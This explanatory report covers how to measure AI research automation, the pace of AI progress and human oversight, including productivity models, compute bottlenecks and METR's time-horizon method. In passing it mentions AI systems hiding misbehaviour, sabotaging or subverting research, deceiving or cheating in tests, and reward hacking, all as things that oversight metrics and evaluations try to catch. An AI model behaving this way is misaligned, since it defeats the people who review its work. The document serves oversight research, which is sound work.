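# Metrics for AI research automation, the pace of AI progress and human oversight

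## What is being measured and why

AI research automation is the use of AI to carry out parts of AI research and development, from writing code to choosing which ideas to test. Researchers at the leading AI companies already hand work to agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor. That work goes into the models behind the next generation of agents. Taken far enough, this loop becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors that do the same in turn. In its full form, the process needs no human work. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that a smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion" of this sort.

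No company has got that far. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of its own research, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its staff still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

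*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes some observers who see this as the early stages of Good's feedback loop and others who see it as better tools, much like the move from machine code to modern programming languages. The difference matters because heavy automation could add to the risks of AI in two ways. People could lose their understanding of how the research works, and faster progress would leave them less time to notice new capabilities and respond.

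### The stages of AI research

Any figure for the automated share of AI research depends on a list of what that research involves. Much of the later work starts from *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), for which Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers on behalf of Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. The interviewees described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, along with reading other people's work and communicating their own. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) roughly follows Owen and divides the core of the loop into four stages, all of which now involve AI to some extent.

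A researcher first has to choose an idea worth testing, and there is early evidence that AI can help with this. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Wen and colleagues had AI systems predict which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks (standard tests of AI performance). In some cases the systems outdid human experts. The researcher then designs the experiment, which mostly means writing code, debugging it and putting together data. An employee of a leading AI company told CSET's workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises during training), far more than he could have made himself.

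The next stage is running the experiment. A small one may need little more than starting the code, but a large training run spreads over many machines and needs watching for signs of failure. In March 2026 Chan and colleagues found only limited data on how well AI does this. By November OpenAI had estimated that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last stage is analysing the results. AI systems draw the charts and pick out patterns across many runs, and researchers routinely have one language model grade the outputs of another, a job that used to need human judgement. But Owen classed explaining the results as one of the harder tasks to automate,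 since it takes deep reasoning about unfamiliar situations.

The stages take up very different amounts of a researcher's day. Six of Owen's eight interviewees stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses are very important to a project, but their accounts suggest that this takes little dedicated time. Engineering and debugging take up most of the day. An AI system could therefore do the work that fills half of a researcher's week while people still make almost all the decisions that determine whether the project succeeds, which is a reason to be careful with measures that count only hours or lines of code.

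Four stages are also rather coarse for tracking change. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) splits the work into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) and more than sixty tasks. The list is modelled on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs task by task, but whose closest entry to an AI researcher includes duties as vague as developing "solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI rates each of its own tasks from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. At 3, the AI does large chunks under close direction, and at 4 it does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Its staff assign the ratings by their own judgement, and Epoch AI concedes that a list based on human habits would fail to capture the work if AI systems came to do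 research in some quite different way. OpenAI has sorted its agents' output by these phases. It found that research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January 2026, that technical help and the monitoring of runs grew notably by August, and that high-level planning remained a minimal fraction.

### Extent, progress and oversight

The extent of automation is how much of AI research is done by AI. Two other quantities also need tracking: the rate of progress, or how fast AI systems are improving, and the state of oversight, or how well people understand and control the research. Each of the three can change without the others. A company might automate nearly all its coding and advance no faster, because the work still has to wait for a few people to set its direction. Progress might also speed up because the company bought more computers. Oversight can weaken while the rate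 of progress stays the same, if staff read less of what their agents produce.

Chan and colleagues want to know both the overall pace of AI progress and whether safety research keeps up with capabilities research. They suspect it may not, because safety is harder to measure. If an AI system hides its misbehaviour, it is difficult to tell whether safety is improving at all. Toner and colleagues use "AI R&D" only for work that improves capabilities, whereas Chan and colleagues include safety and security research, so the same company could truthfully report a different level of automation under each definition.

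Oversight needs the most careful definition of the three. In the framework of Chan and colleagues, an actor has oversight of AI research to the extent that the actor understands the process and exercises informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. Four terms follow from this:

- Oversight demand is how much oversight the research process needs.
- Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it: expertise, staff time, monitoring tools.
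- Oversight achieved is how much understanding and control people actually have.
- The oversight gap is demand minus oversight achieved.

Capacity is deliberately left out of the subtraction because a company can have skilled reviewers and good tools and still skip the review because it takes money or time. The framework tracks whether demand for oversight is rising or falling, rather than setting an absolute level that counts as enough, since people weigh safety against cost and speed differently.

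Automation can widen or narrow the gap, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a research team makes 100 code changes a week, and all of them need and get careful review. The gap is zero. The team then starts using agents, and the number of changes rises to 500. If people still review only 100, then 400 changes a week enter the codebase without the review they need. But the agents have also freed much of the researchers' time. If the researchers spend that time on review, they might get through 300 changes, and a dependable AI review tool might handle the other 200, which would close the gap. Or the agents might become so reliable that only one change in five needs careful review, which brings the number back to the 100 that people already review. The gap therefore depends heavily on how the team uses the freed time. If all of it goes into making more capable models, the team could do more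 review but doesn't, and the gap widens.

A count of code changes leaves out several ways that automating research could affect oversight. Automated research might produce results that people find hard to follow, such as ones that rest on novel mathematics. Faster progress makes each decision more consequential, since a choice to train the next model could bring a much larger jump in capability than it does today. Researchers who no longer write code may also lose the detailed knowledge they would need to spot an error. One of Owen's interviewees said in 2024, well before most of this automation, that when the work is new, writing it yourself and seeing each decision helps you learn to debug it later. Automation could also make oversight easier. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems leave extensive logs of their work, and that a company can monitor an agent continuously in a way that no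 human employee would tolerate.

### How the list of metrics came about

Calls for better data grew over about two years. When Owen asked the eight interviewees how they would test for automation, five suggested measuring how much more productive researchers become with AI tools, rather than what agents can do alone. The two who expected the fastest automation wanted tests of agents, while the two most doubtful were the keenest on studying productivity. Owen proposed measuring how much time researchers spend on each task as a natural next step.

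In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, proposed measuring how far leading AI developers had automated their research. This was the last of four priority actions in METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a submission to the US government on its planned AI Action Plan. As an example METR suggested the ratio of a company's research spending on computing to its spending on labour, which it called a "bellwether" for a faster pace of research.

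CSET held a closed-door workshop that July with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. In the resulting report, published in January 2026, Toner and colleagues concluded that the existing evidence was not good enough to measure or forecast automation, and that outsiders depended almost entirely on the patchy information companies chose to release. (Some companies have since begun to publish more.) They listed indicators under three headings: broad AI capabilities, benchmarks for research tasks, and signs from inside companies. They considered three indicators especially valuable and feasible to collect immediately: the length of task that AI can complete, measurements of the pace of AI research, and researchers' own impressions.

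Workshop participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or a slower climb to a plateau, and each camp could explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other. For example, if models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, one person may see a basic limit on their intelligence, while another blames poor software that somebody will soon fix. Toner and colleagues therefore doubt that new data would settle the argument in advance, though they still want it collected. That seems right, and the data is useful for more than forecasting. Whichever camp is correct, a company needs to know whether errors are getting past its reviewers now.

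Chan and colleagues published the fullest set of proposals in March 2026 in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which starts from the limits of benchmarks. A high score shows that an AI system can do a task under test conditions, but not how much work it takes on in a real company, where goals are vague, projects depend on one another and new tools fit badly with old habits. Most benchmarks cover software engineering, and very few cover the choice of ideas. Test questions can leak into training data, and scores depend on the software wrapped around the model. Benchmarks also become less useful over time. In a short summary with the same title, the researchers note that this happens even to the tests behind METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given probability), which METR designed to resist it. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and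 colleagues reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

Perhaps the more serious objection is that benchmarks are almost no use for measuring consequences. They cannot show whether AI helps safety teams as much as other teams, or how often human reviewers miss its mistakes. Chan and colleagues therefore propose 14 metrics in four groups. Experimental metrics come from controlled tests of AI systems, survey metrics from asking staff, operational metrics from monitoring research as it happens, and organisational metrics from a company's structure, budget and rules.

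| Group | Metric | What it records | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 1. Performance on research tasks | AI scores on tasks such as replicating papers or picking ideas | Extent, progress |
| Experimental | 2. Team comparisons | Results of people alone, AI alone, and both together | Extent, progress, oversight demand |
| Experimental | 3. Oversight red-teaming | Share of staged sabotage attempts that a company's oversight systems catch | Oversight capacity |
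| Experimental | 4. Misalignment evaluations | Tendency and ability of models to sabotage, deceive or cheat in tests | Oversight demand |
| Experimental | 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computation needed for a fixed level of performance | Extent, progress |
| Survey | 6. Staff views | Researchers' own estimates of their AI use and productivity gains | Extent, progress, oversight capacity |
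| Survey | 7. AI in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a training run | Extent, oversight achieved, oversight demand |
| Operational | 8. Researcher time | Share of working time on each activity | Extent, oversight achieved |
| Operational | 9. Oversight retrospectives | Share of AI-generated work with defects, by level of review | Oversight achieved, oversight demand |
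| Operational | 10. Subversion incidents | Number and severity of AI attempts to subvert real research | Oversight demand |
| Organisational | 11. Headcount and performance | Number and seniority of researchers, and the spread in their performance | Extent, progress, oversight capacity, oversight achieved |
| Organisational | 12. Distribution of compute | Computing power that goes to each activity, including internal agents | Extent |
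| Organisational | 13. Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of all research spending | Extent |
| Organisational | 14. Permission lists | Actions that AI may take, and the human approval each requires | Extent, oversight demand |

Ten of the metrics bear on the extent of automation but only five on progress, and of those five, only compute efficiency measures progress directly. The other four mostly allow comparisons, such as between the gains of a safety team and those of a team that trains new models. For oversight, the retrospectives in row 9 come closest to measuring the oversight gap itself. If defects in AI-generated work become more common, the gap has probably widened, and if the level of review has stayed the same, demand for oversight has probably risen. However, the retrospectives can only count defects that somebody eventually finds.

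Few of these metrics mean much alone. Capital share rises when agents replace staff, but also when a company pays for a larger training run or when chips become more expensive. Data on how compute is distributed help separate these cases, because heavier use of agents would show up as more compute spent on running models inside the company. Chan and colleagues also pair AI involvement in high-stakes decisions with defects in AI-generated work, because greater involvement would be much more worrying if defects were rising at the same time.

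### Leading and lagging indicators

Some metrics are leading indicators, which move before the change of interest, and others are lagging indicators, which move after it. Benchmark scores can lead, because an AI system has to be able to do a task before a company can hand it over. Spending, staffing and working time tend to lag, because they reflect automation that has already happened. Red-teaming can give an early signal about oversight by revealing that a company's monitoring misses sabotage before any AI system actually attempts it, but it does not show how likely such an attempt is.

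Chan and colleagues admit that many of their proposed metrics lag. By the time one of them shows a worrying trend, much of the chance to act on it may have gone. Headcount is one example. Toner and colleagues point out that if AI took over research quickly, it could sideline human employees well before hiring and firing changed. Headcount might even rise for a while, because AI makes people more valuable as long as some essential work still needs them, and a company may well hire more of them before it needs fewer.

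Leading indicators come early, but nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a date or a degree of automation. Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks on a ladder that runs from software and hardware engineering, through conducting experiments and coming up with ideas, to strategy and leadership. Full automation requires AI to do the tasks at the top of the ladder, and they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. Data on those rungs may not arrive until shortly before full automation does. As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring how long AI takes to get from one rung to the next, which may give some indication of when it will reach the last.

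Even a complete set of automation metrics could show little change when AI progress speeds up most. Chan and colleagues describe a company that has automated almost everything except one activity, such as setting the overall direction of research. Its measured automation would be very high, but its pace of progress might have barely changed. If AI then took over that last activity, progress could accelerate dramatically while measured automation rose only slightly.

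## How automation of tasks relates to faster progress

A claim that AI makes research "ten times faster" could refer to one task, one researcher or a whole company, and the figure is usually smaller for a researcher than for a task, and smaller still for a company. Task speedup is how many times faster somebody finishes a given task with AI than without it. A researcher's productivity is the amount of useful research they complete in a fixed period, so it depends on every task in the job, including those where AI is little help. The progress multiplier is the rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a stated reference period, or by the rate expected without AI help. It depends on people, computing power and how hard the next improvement is to find.

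### From a faster task to a faster researcher

Take a project that needs 40 hours of a researcher's time, 20 for coding and 20 for everything else, such as choosing the question and interpreting the results. AI then makes the coding ten times faster. The coding now takes two hours, but the other 20 hours remain, so the project takes 22 hours and the researcher gets through about 1.8 times as many projects. In general, if AI speeds up a share f of working time by a factor of s, productivity rises by a factor of

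1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl's 1967 argument about the limits of parallel computing. The term 1 − f is the share of the original time spent on work that AI doesn't speed up, and f/s is the time the rest takes with AI. With f = 0.8 and the same tenfold speedup, productivity rises to 3.6 times its original level. If AI instead did all the coding in the first example instantly, the researcher's output would only double, because the other half of the original work would remain.

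The share f has to reflect how researchers spent their time before AI arrived. In the example, coding now takes two of the researcher's 22 hours, or 9%. A company that surveyed its staff today and put 9% into the formula would conclude that AI had raised productivity by less than 10%.

The formula also assumes that every project needs coding and other work in the same proportions as before. But researchers who can get code with little effort may run more experiments, or build tools they would once have done without.

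### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to work out how much more productive this makes the company's researchers.

An eightfold rise in the amount of code would be very hard to explain if researchers had to do coding and their other tasks in fixed proportions. Economists call such tasks strict complements. If coding once took a share h of researchers' time, then even instant coding could raise output, and the amount of code with it, by a factor of at most 1/(1 − h). For h = 0.5 that is a doubling, and an eightfold rise would require coding to have taken at least seven-eighths of their time. So either Anthropic's researchers have changed the mix of their work, or much of the new code is not equivalent to the old.

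Kwa's main calculation assumes that the mix has changed. It uses a standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which research output equals code to the power h times other work to the power 1 − h. Each extra line of code raises output, but by less than the one before. If AI helps only with coding and h is 0.5, eight times the code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

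That model fixes how easily code can stand in for other work. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 for strict complements, 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case and higher for close substitutes such as butter and margarine. If AI makes coding g times faster and researchers divide their time in the best way, their productivity rises by a factor of

(h × g^(σ−1) + 1 − h)^(1/(σ−1))

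Setting σ to 0 gives the bottleneck formula. Nobody outside Anthropic knows σ or g, but the eightfold rise in code output determines g for any given σ. If σ is 0.5, coding must have become 23 times faster, and researchers must now spend only 17% of their time on it and the rest on the tasks that limit their progress. Productivity has then risen 2.75 times. If σ is 3, coding is only 4.2 times faster but takes up 95% of their time, and productivity has risen 3.07 times. The productivity gain barely depends on σ, partly by coincidence, because the effect of σ almost cancels out when code output has risen about 7.4 times, which is close to eight.

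Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, which gave a gain of 2.3 to 2.7 times. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, meaning that AI is as useful as having every researcher work 2.5 times faster at everything. This is worth more than having 2.5 times as many researchers, because people working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. The estimate would be higher if AI also helped with work other than coding.

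The value chosen for h, the share of time that coding used to take, is a weak point. Kwa set it at 0.5 because that was roughly the median of the values people considered reasonable, and conceded that a fuller analysis should vary it. In the Cobb-Douglas version, the claim that productivity has more than doubled fails if h is below a third, because the cube root of eight is two.

The argument also depends on a line of new code being worth as much as a line of old code, but AI may write more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold, and the productivity gain to between 1.8 and 2.1 times. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than this, because output per person jumped from 2.5 to 5.8 times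 the old level in a single quarter, when AI was already writing most of the code.

Some of the new code does something new but is barely useful. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR now generate diagrams of the links between all the tasks in a project, which they would never have written by hand. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thought a doubling of productivity was plausible but objected to relying so heavily on one metric. Rush pointed out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. The Cobb-Douglas model would then give a productivity gain of only 1.6 times.

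In replying to the problem of low-value code, Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time to get the most research done, and so would not write much code that isn't worth the effort. One reader replied that anyone who is confident that code cannot easily replace other work should conclude that the researchers are using their time badly. They might be doing so because coding with AI is fun, and because a company that publicises its code output gives staff a reason to produce more of it. Readers also pointed out that much of the code may go into products such as Claude Code, which earn money without advancing research. One of these readers, a developer, reported testing product ideas faster than before but finding good ones about as often.

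These objections seem strong enough that the eightfold figure cannot establish a doubling, though it would be hard to reconcile with no gain at all. One suggestion in the comments would narrow the range with little effort. Researchers would give AI systems large samples of human and AI code, have them delete every line they can without changing what the code does, and compare how much is left.

### Computing power as a second input

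Even a reliable figure for researchers' productivity would overstate how much progress speeds up, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Kwa uses a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. With the same compute, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make research only 1.8 times as fast, and they would need to be 3.5 times as productive to double its speed. Kwa's estimate therefore does not conflict with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling its pace of progress.

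The weights are guesses. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess that a fourfold speedup of labour would make progress 1.75 times as fast, which implies a weight on labour of about 0.4. The same post estimates, with low confidence, that the actual speedup of labour is about 1.55 times, which would make progress only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast on either weighting.

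All of these multipliers compare progress with what the same company would achieve on the same computers without AI. A comparison with an earlier year can give a very different number, which is also an accurate measure of acceleration. Kwa imagines a company whose researchers become 3.5 times as productive over two years while its computing power grows eightfold. AI assistance doubles the speed of research, but the productivity gain and the added computing power together make research five times as fast as it was two years earlier.

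Greenblatt's rule is itself a Cobb-Douglas function, so it takes for granted that labour and compute can replace each other to a moderate extent. Suppose instead that σ could take any value, that the two inputs have equal weight, and that automation multiplies the amount of research labour while the number of chips stays the same. Research effort then rises as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour |
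|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict complements) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 266 |

For modest amounts of automation, the rows give fairly similar results. For a thousandfold increase in research labour, which a company might get by running huge numbers of AI researchers, the result depends almost entirely on σ. If σ is below 1, there is a limit to how much progress can speed up, however much labour is added. Complementarity between labour and compute also slows progress more than complementarity between coding and other work, because researchers can move their hours from one task to another but cannot convert them into chips.

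*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by using far more compute per employee, compute and employees are probably substitutes. On this basis, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58.

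A second version of the estimate counts how many near-full-scale experiments a company can afford, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about the largest models as those models grow. Computation got cheaper, but the cost of each of these experiments rose faster than wages. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean strict complements.

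The data are not enough to determine which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio changed much over the decade, the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, when they recalculated the price of compute.

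Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argues that automating AI research alone probably would not accelerate AI progress. The economists' case for a compute bottleneck takes values of σ from studies of the wider economy, where labour and capital tend to be complements, and applies them to AI research. These values imply a fairly low ceiling on speed even before ideas become harder to find. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out this argument and replies that figures from other industries are only a weak starting point for AI research.

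Daniel Eth and Davidson also see a way round the bottleneck. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they point out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so a company with a fixed stock of chips could run more experiments as its algorithms improved. But Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms make experiments and the largest training runs more efficient by the same proportion. If useful experiments have to keep up with the largest models, the number a company can run stays the same.

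Much of the disagreement is thus about whether small experiments are a good guide to large models. If AI systems became better than people at extrapolating from small runs, the bottleneck would be less severe. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have called for experiments on the question in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. A company could randomly assign extra researchers to some teams and extra compute to others, then compare what they achieve. It would be much cheaper, though less reliable, to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

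### When progress feeds on itself

Researchers model the feedback loop between AI and AI research to study whether each round of improvement leads to a larger or smaller one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) look for conditions under which acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI capabilities improve faster and faster even if the company developing them adds no more people or computers.

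The main obstacle to this acceleration is that improvements become harder to find. In recent years, research effort at AI companies has roughly tripled annually, and so has algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level). Effort had to triple each year just to keep efficiency growing at a steady rate. So for AI to sustain the acceleration alone, a tripling of efficiency must improve AI enough to triple research effort.

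Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. A tripling of efficiency adds about seven points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must in turn triple research effort, so each point must add about 15%. The researchers compare this with a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speedup from AI, after the ECI had risen 16 points since early 2025. That comes to about 9% a point, and they consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. On these numbers the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though the researchers think the effect of each point is growing.

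Their threshold rests on a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of a tenfold yearly gain, which covers more of the development process. Using the 2026 figure in the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% from the survey. But research effort has probably grown faster lately as companies run more agents, which would push the threshold back up. In a note for METR (2026), two of them called the calibration "very loose" and said that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

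*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the self-improvement loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next, and below 1 they fade. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees faster progress, and progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, for instance because a company is buying more chips. A graph of capabilities over time is therefore, by itself, poor evidence about the loop. Knowing how much each new model adds to the research behind its successor would help more.

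Revenue from better AI can strengthen the loop by paying for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this effect with progress in several fields of research. In its simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks did not change that result if automation spread through the remaining tasks fast enough.

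Acceleration might also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process whose total compute is the sum of what two steps use, where AI helps to improve only one step. Progress speeds up at first, but the improved step soon accounts for hardly any of the total, and the other step limits further progress. They expect such spurts because AI should help most where results are easy to check, as in making code run faster, and less where they are expensive to check, as in designing a new model architecture.

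### The last human task

A bottleneck that ends a spurt can also hide how close a company is to a much larger spurt. Chan and colleagues' example of a company that had automated everything except its research direction is an extreme case of the bottleneck formula. The table shows the gain in productivity as AI speeds up a growing share of the original work by a factor of 10 or 100.

| Share of original work sped up | Task speedup of 10 | Task speedup of 100 |
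|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

If automation makes each task 100 times faster, automating the first half of the work doubles productivity, while going from 95% to 100% automation multiplies it by six. Years of high automation and ordinary progress would therefore be weak evidence that progress will stay ordinary when the last tasks are automated.

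Forecasts of when coding will be fully automated depend heavily on how much progress speeds up before then. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) pushed the date back by about three to five years, in significant part because it predicted smaller speedups along the way.

The effect of automating the last human task also depends on computing power. If labour and compute are strong complements, a company that automates this task will soon run short of compute for experiments, and progress will speed up much less than the table suggests. If they are substitutes, most of the speed-up could occur, even though the share of work automated would be the same in both cases.

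A company could make it easier to see this point approaching by reporting how much human work remains. Going from 95% to 99% automated cuts the human work in a typical project by four-fifths, say from 50 hours to 10, though the percentage rises by only four points. The company would also need to say what people do in those hours, since ten hours of routine approvals may be much easier to automate than ten hours of deciding what to study next.

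## Tests of AI systems on research tasks

To learn which remaining human tasks AI could take over, researchers give AI systems problems under controlled conditions and compare the results with those of human experts. The first such benchmarks have mostly been superseded. *RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, gave agents and experts the same machine-learning engineering problems when no other highly realistic test allowed that comparison. METR later added the problems to a larger collection. CORE-Bench required agents to reproduce published results from the original code and data. Sayash Kapoor, one of its creators, declared it solved in December 2025.

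PaperBench requires agents to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. Developers can now train agents directly for this skill on large sets of replication tasks. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) presents one such set, built for this purpose. A high replication score is therefore weaker evidence than it once was of how well an agent would handle research it hadn't practised. The more informative tests now use longer tasks, or tasks whose answers the AI system could not have seen.

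### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses an AI system's ability as a length of human working time. METR estimates it using a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set it used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, some as simple as looking up a fact. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR first measures how long the tasks take people by paying skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to finish each task as quickly as they can. A task typically gets about four human attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR counts only the successful attempts and takes the geometric mean of their times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a re-analysis by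 the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), reports that METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

The AI agent then attempts each task six times, with limits on running time and on how much text it may produce. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent passes by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task.

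Next, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's probability of success, p, to the time t that the task takes a person:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The number α is higher for more capable agents, and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Large families of similar tasks get less weight so they don't dominate the fit. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.5. The left side is then zero, so log₂ t equals α/β. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon.

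For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, the curve predicts success in 65% of attempts at one-hour tasks, 35% at four-hour tasks and 23% at eight-hour tasks. The agent's 80% horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. That is about the ratio METR found in its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

A company that wanted to leave agents unsupervised would care more about a 99% success rate. The 99% horizon on the same curve is only 36 seconds, so METR would have to design and time many very short tasks. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimated that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths. Almost none of them could be faulty, because if 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

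An agent's "time horizon" measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do, based on how long they take people, although the name leads people to think that it measures how long the agent can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length is based on the time a capable newcomer needs. Somebody who already knew the project would often need less time, so a two-hour horizon covers less than two hours of an experienced employee's work.

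### A faster trend and a shortage of long tasks

The original paper found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. When METR (2026) introduced a larger task set in January, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but among models released since 2024 the horizon had been doubling roughly every four months. A four-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by eight each year, compared with 3.3 for a seven-month doubling time.

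In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours and a very wide margin of error. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When an agent succeeds on most of the tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate its limit, so the task length at which it is estimated to succeed half the time depends on a handful of the longest tasks. The human data were also weakest for these tasks, since METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in the set.

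Small choices in the analysis matter more under these conditions. In March, METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones (METR, 2026).

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update that added more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. It also included a newer capability index, the MCI, which has its own statistical model. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

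Models performed much less impressively on the open-ended tasks. In one, they had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, links the difference to reinforcement learning, which has driven the gains in coding and mathematics. Developers can apply it easily where a program can check the answer, but much less easily to a choice of research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong.

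That contrast is also much of the reason measurement is difficult. A week-long task with a clear answer is expensive to build and to time. For a task without a clear answer, METR needs its own experts to read and judge every attempt.

METR has already had to look beyond its standard tasks when assessing a new model. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. The evidence was mainly one task, a variant of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, along with information supplied by Anthropic. METR thought it unlikely, though not certain, that the model could fully automate AI research. (Anthropic also had the chance to review and edit the published summary.)

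### How far to trust the trend

The growth rate is more dependable than any single time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves rose by 28% to 47% when the calculation accounted for failed human attempts, and an error as large as the usual spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

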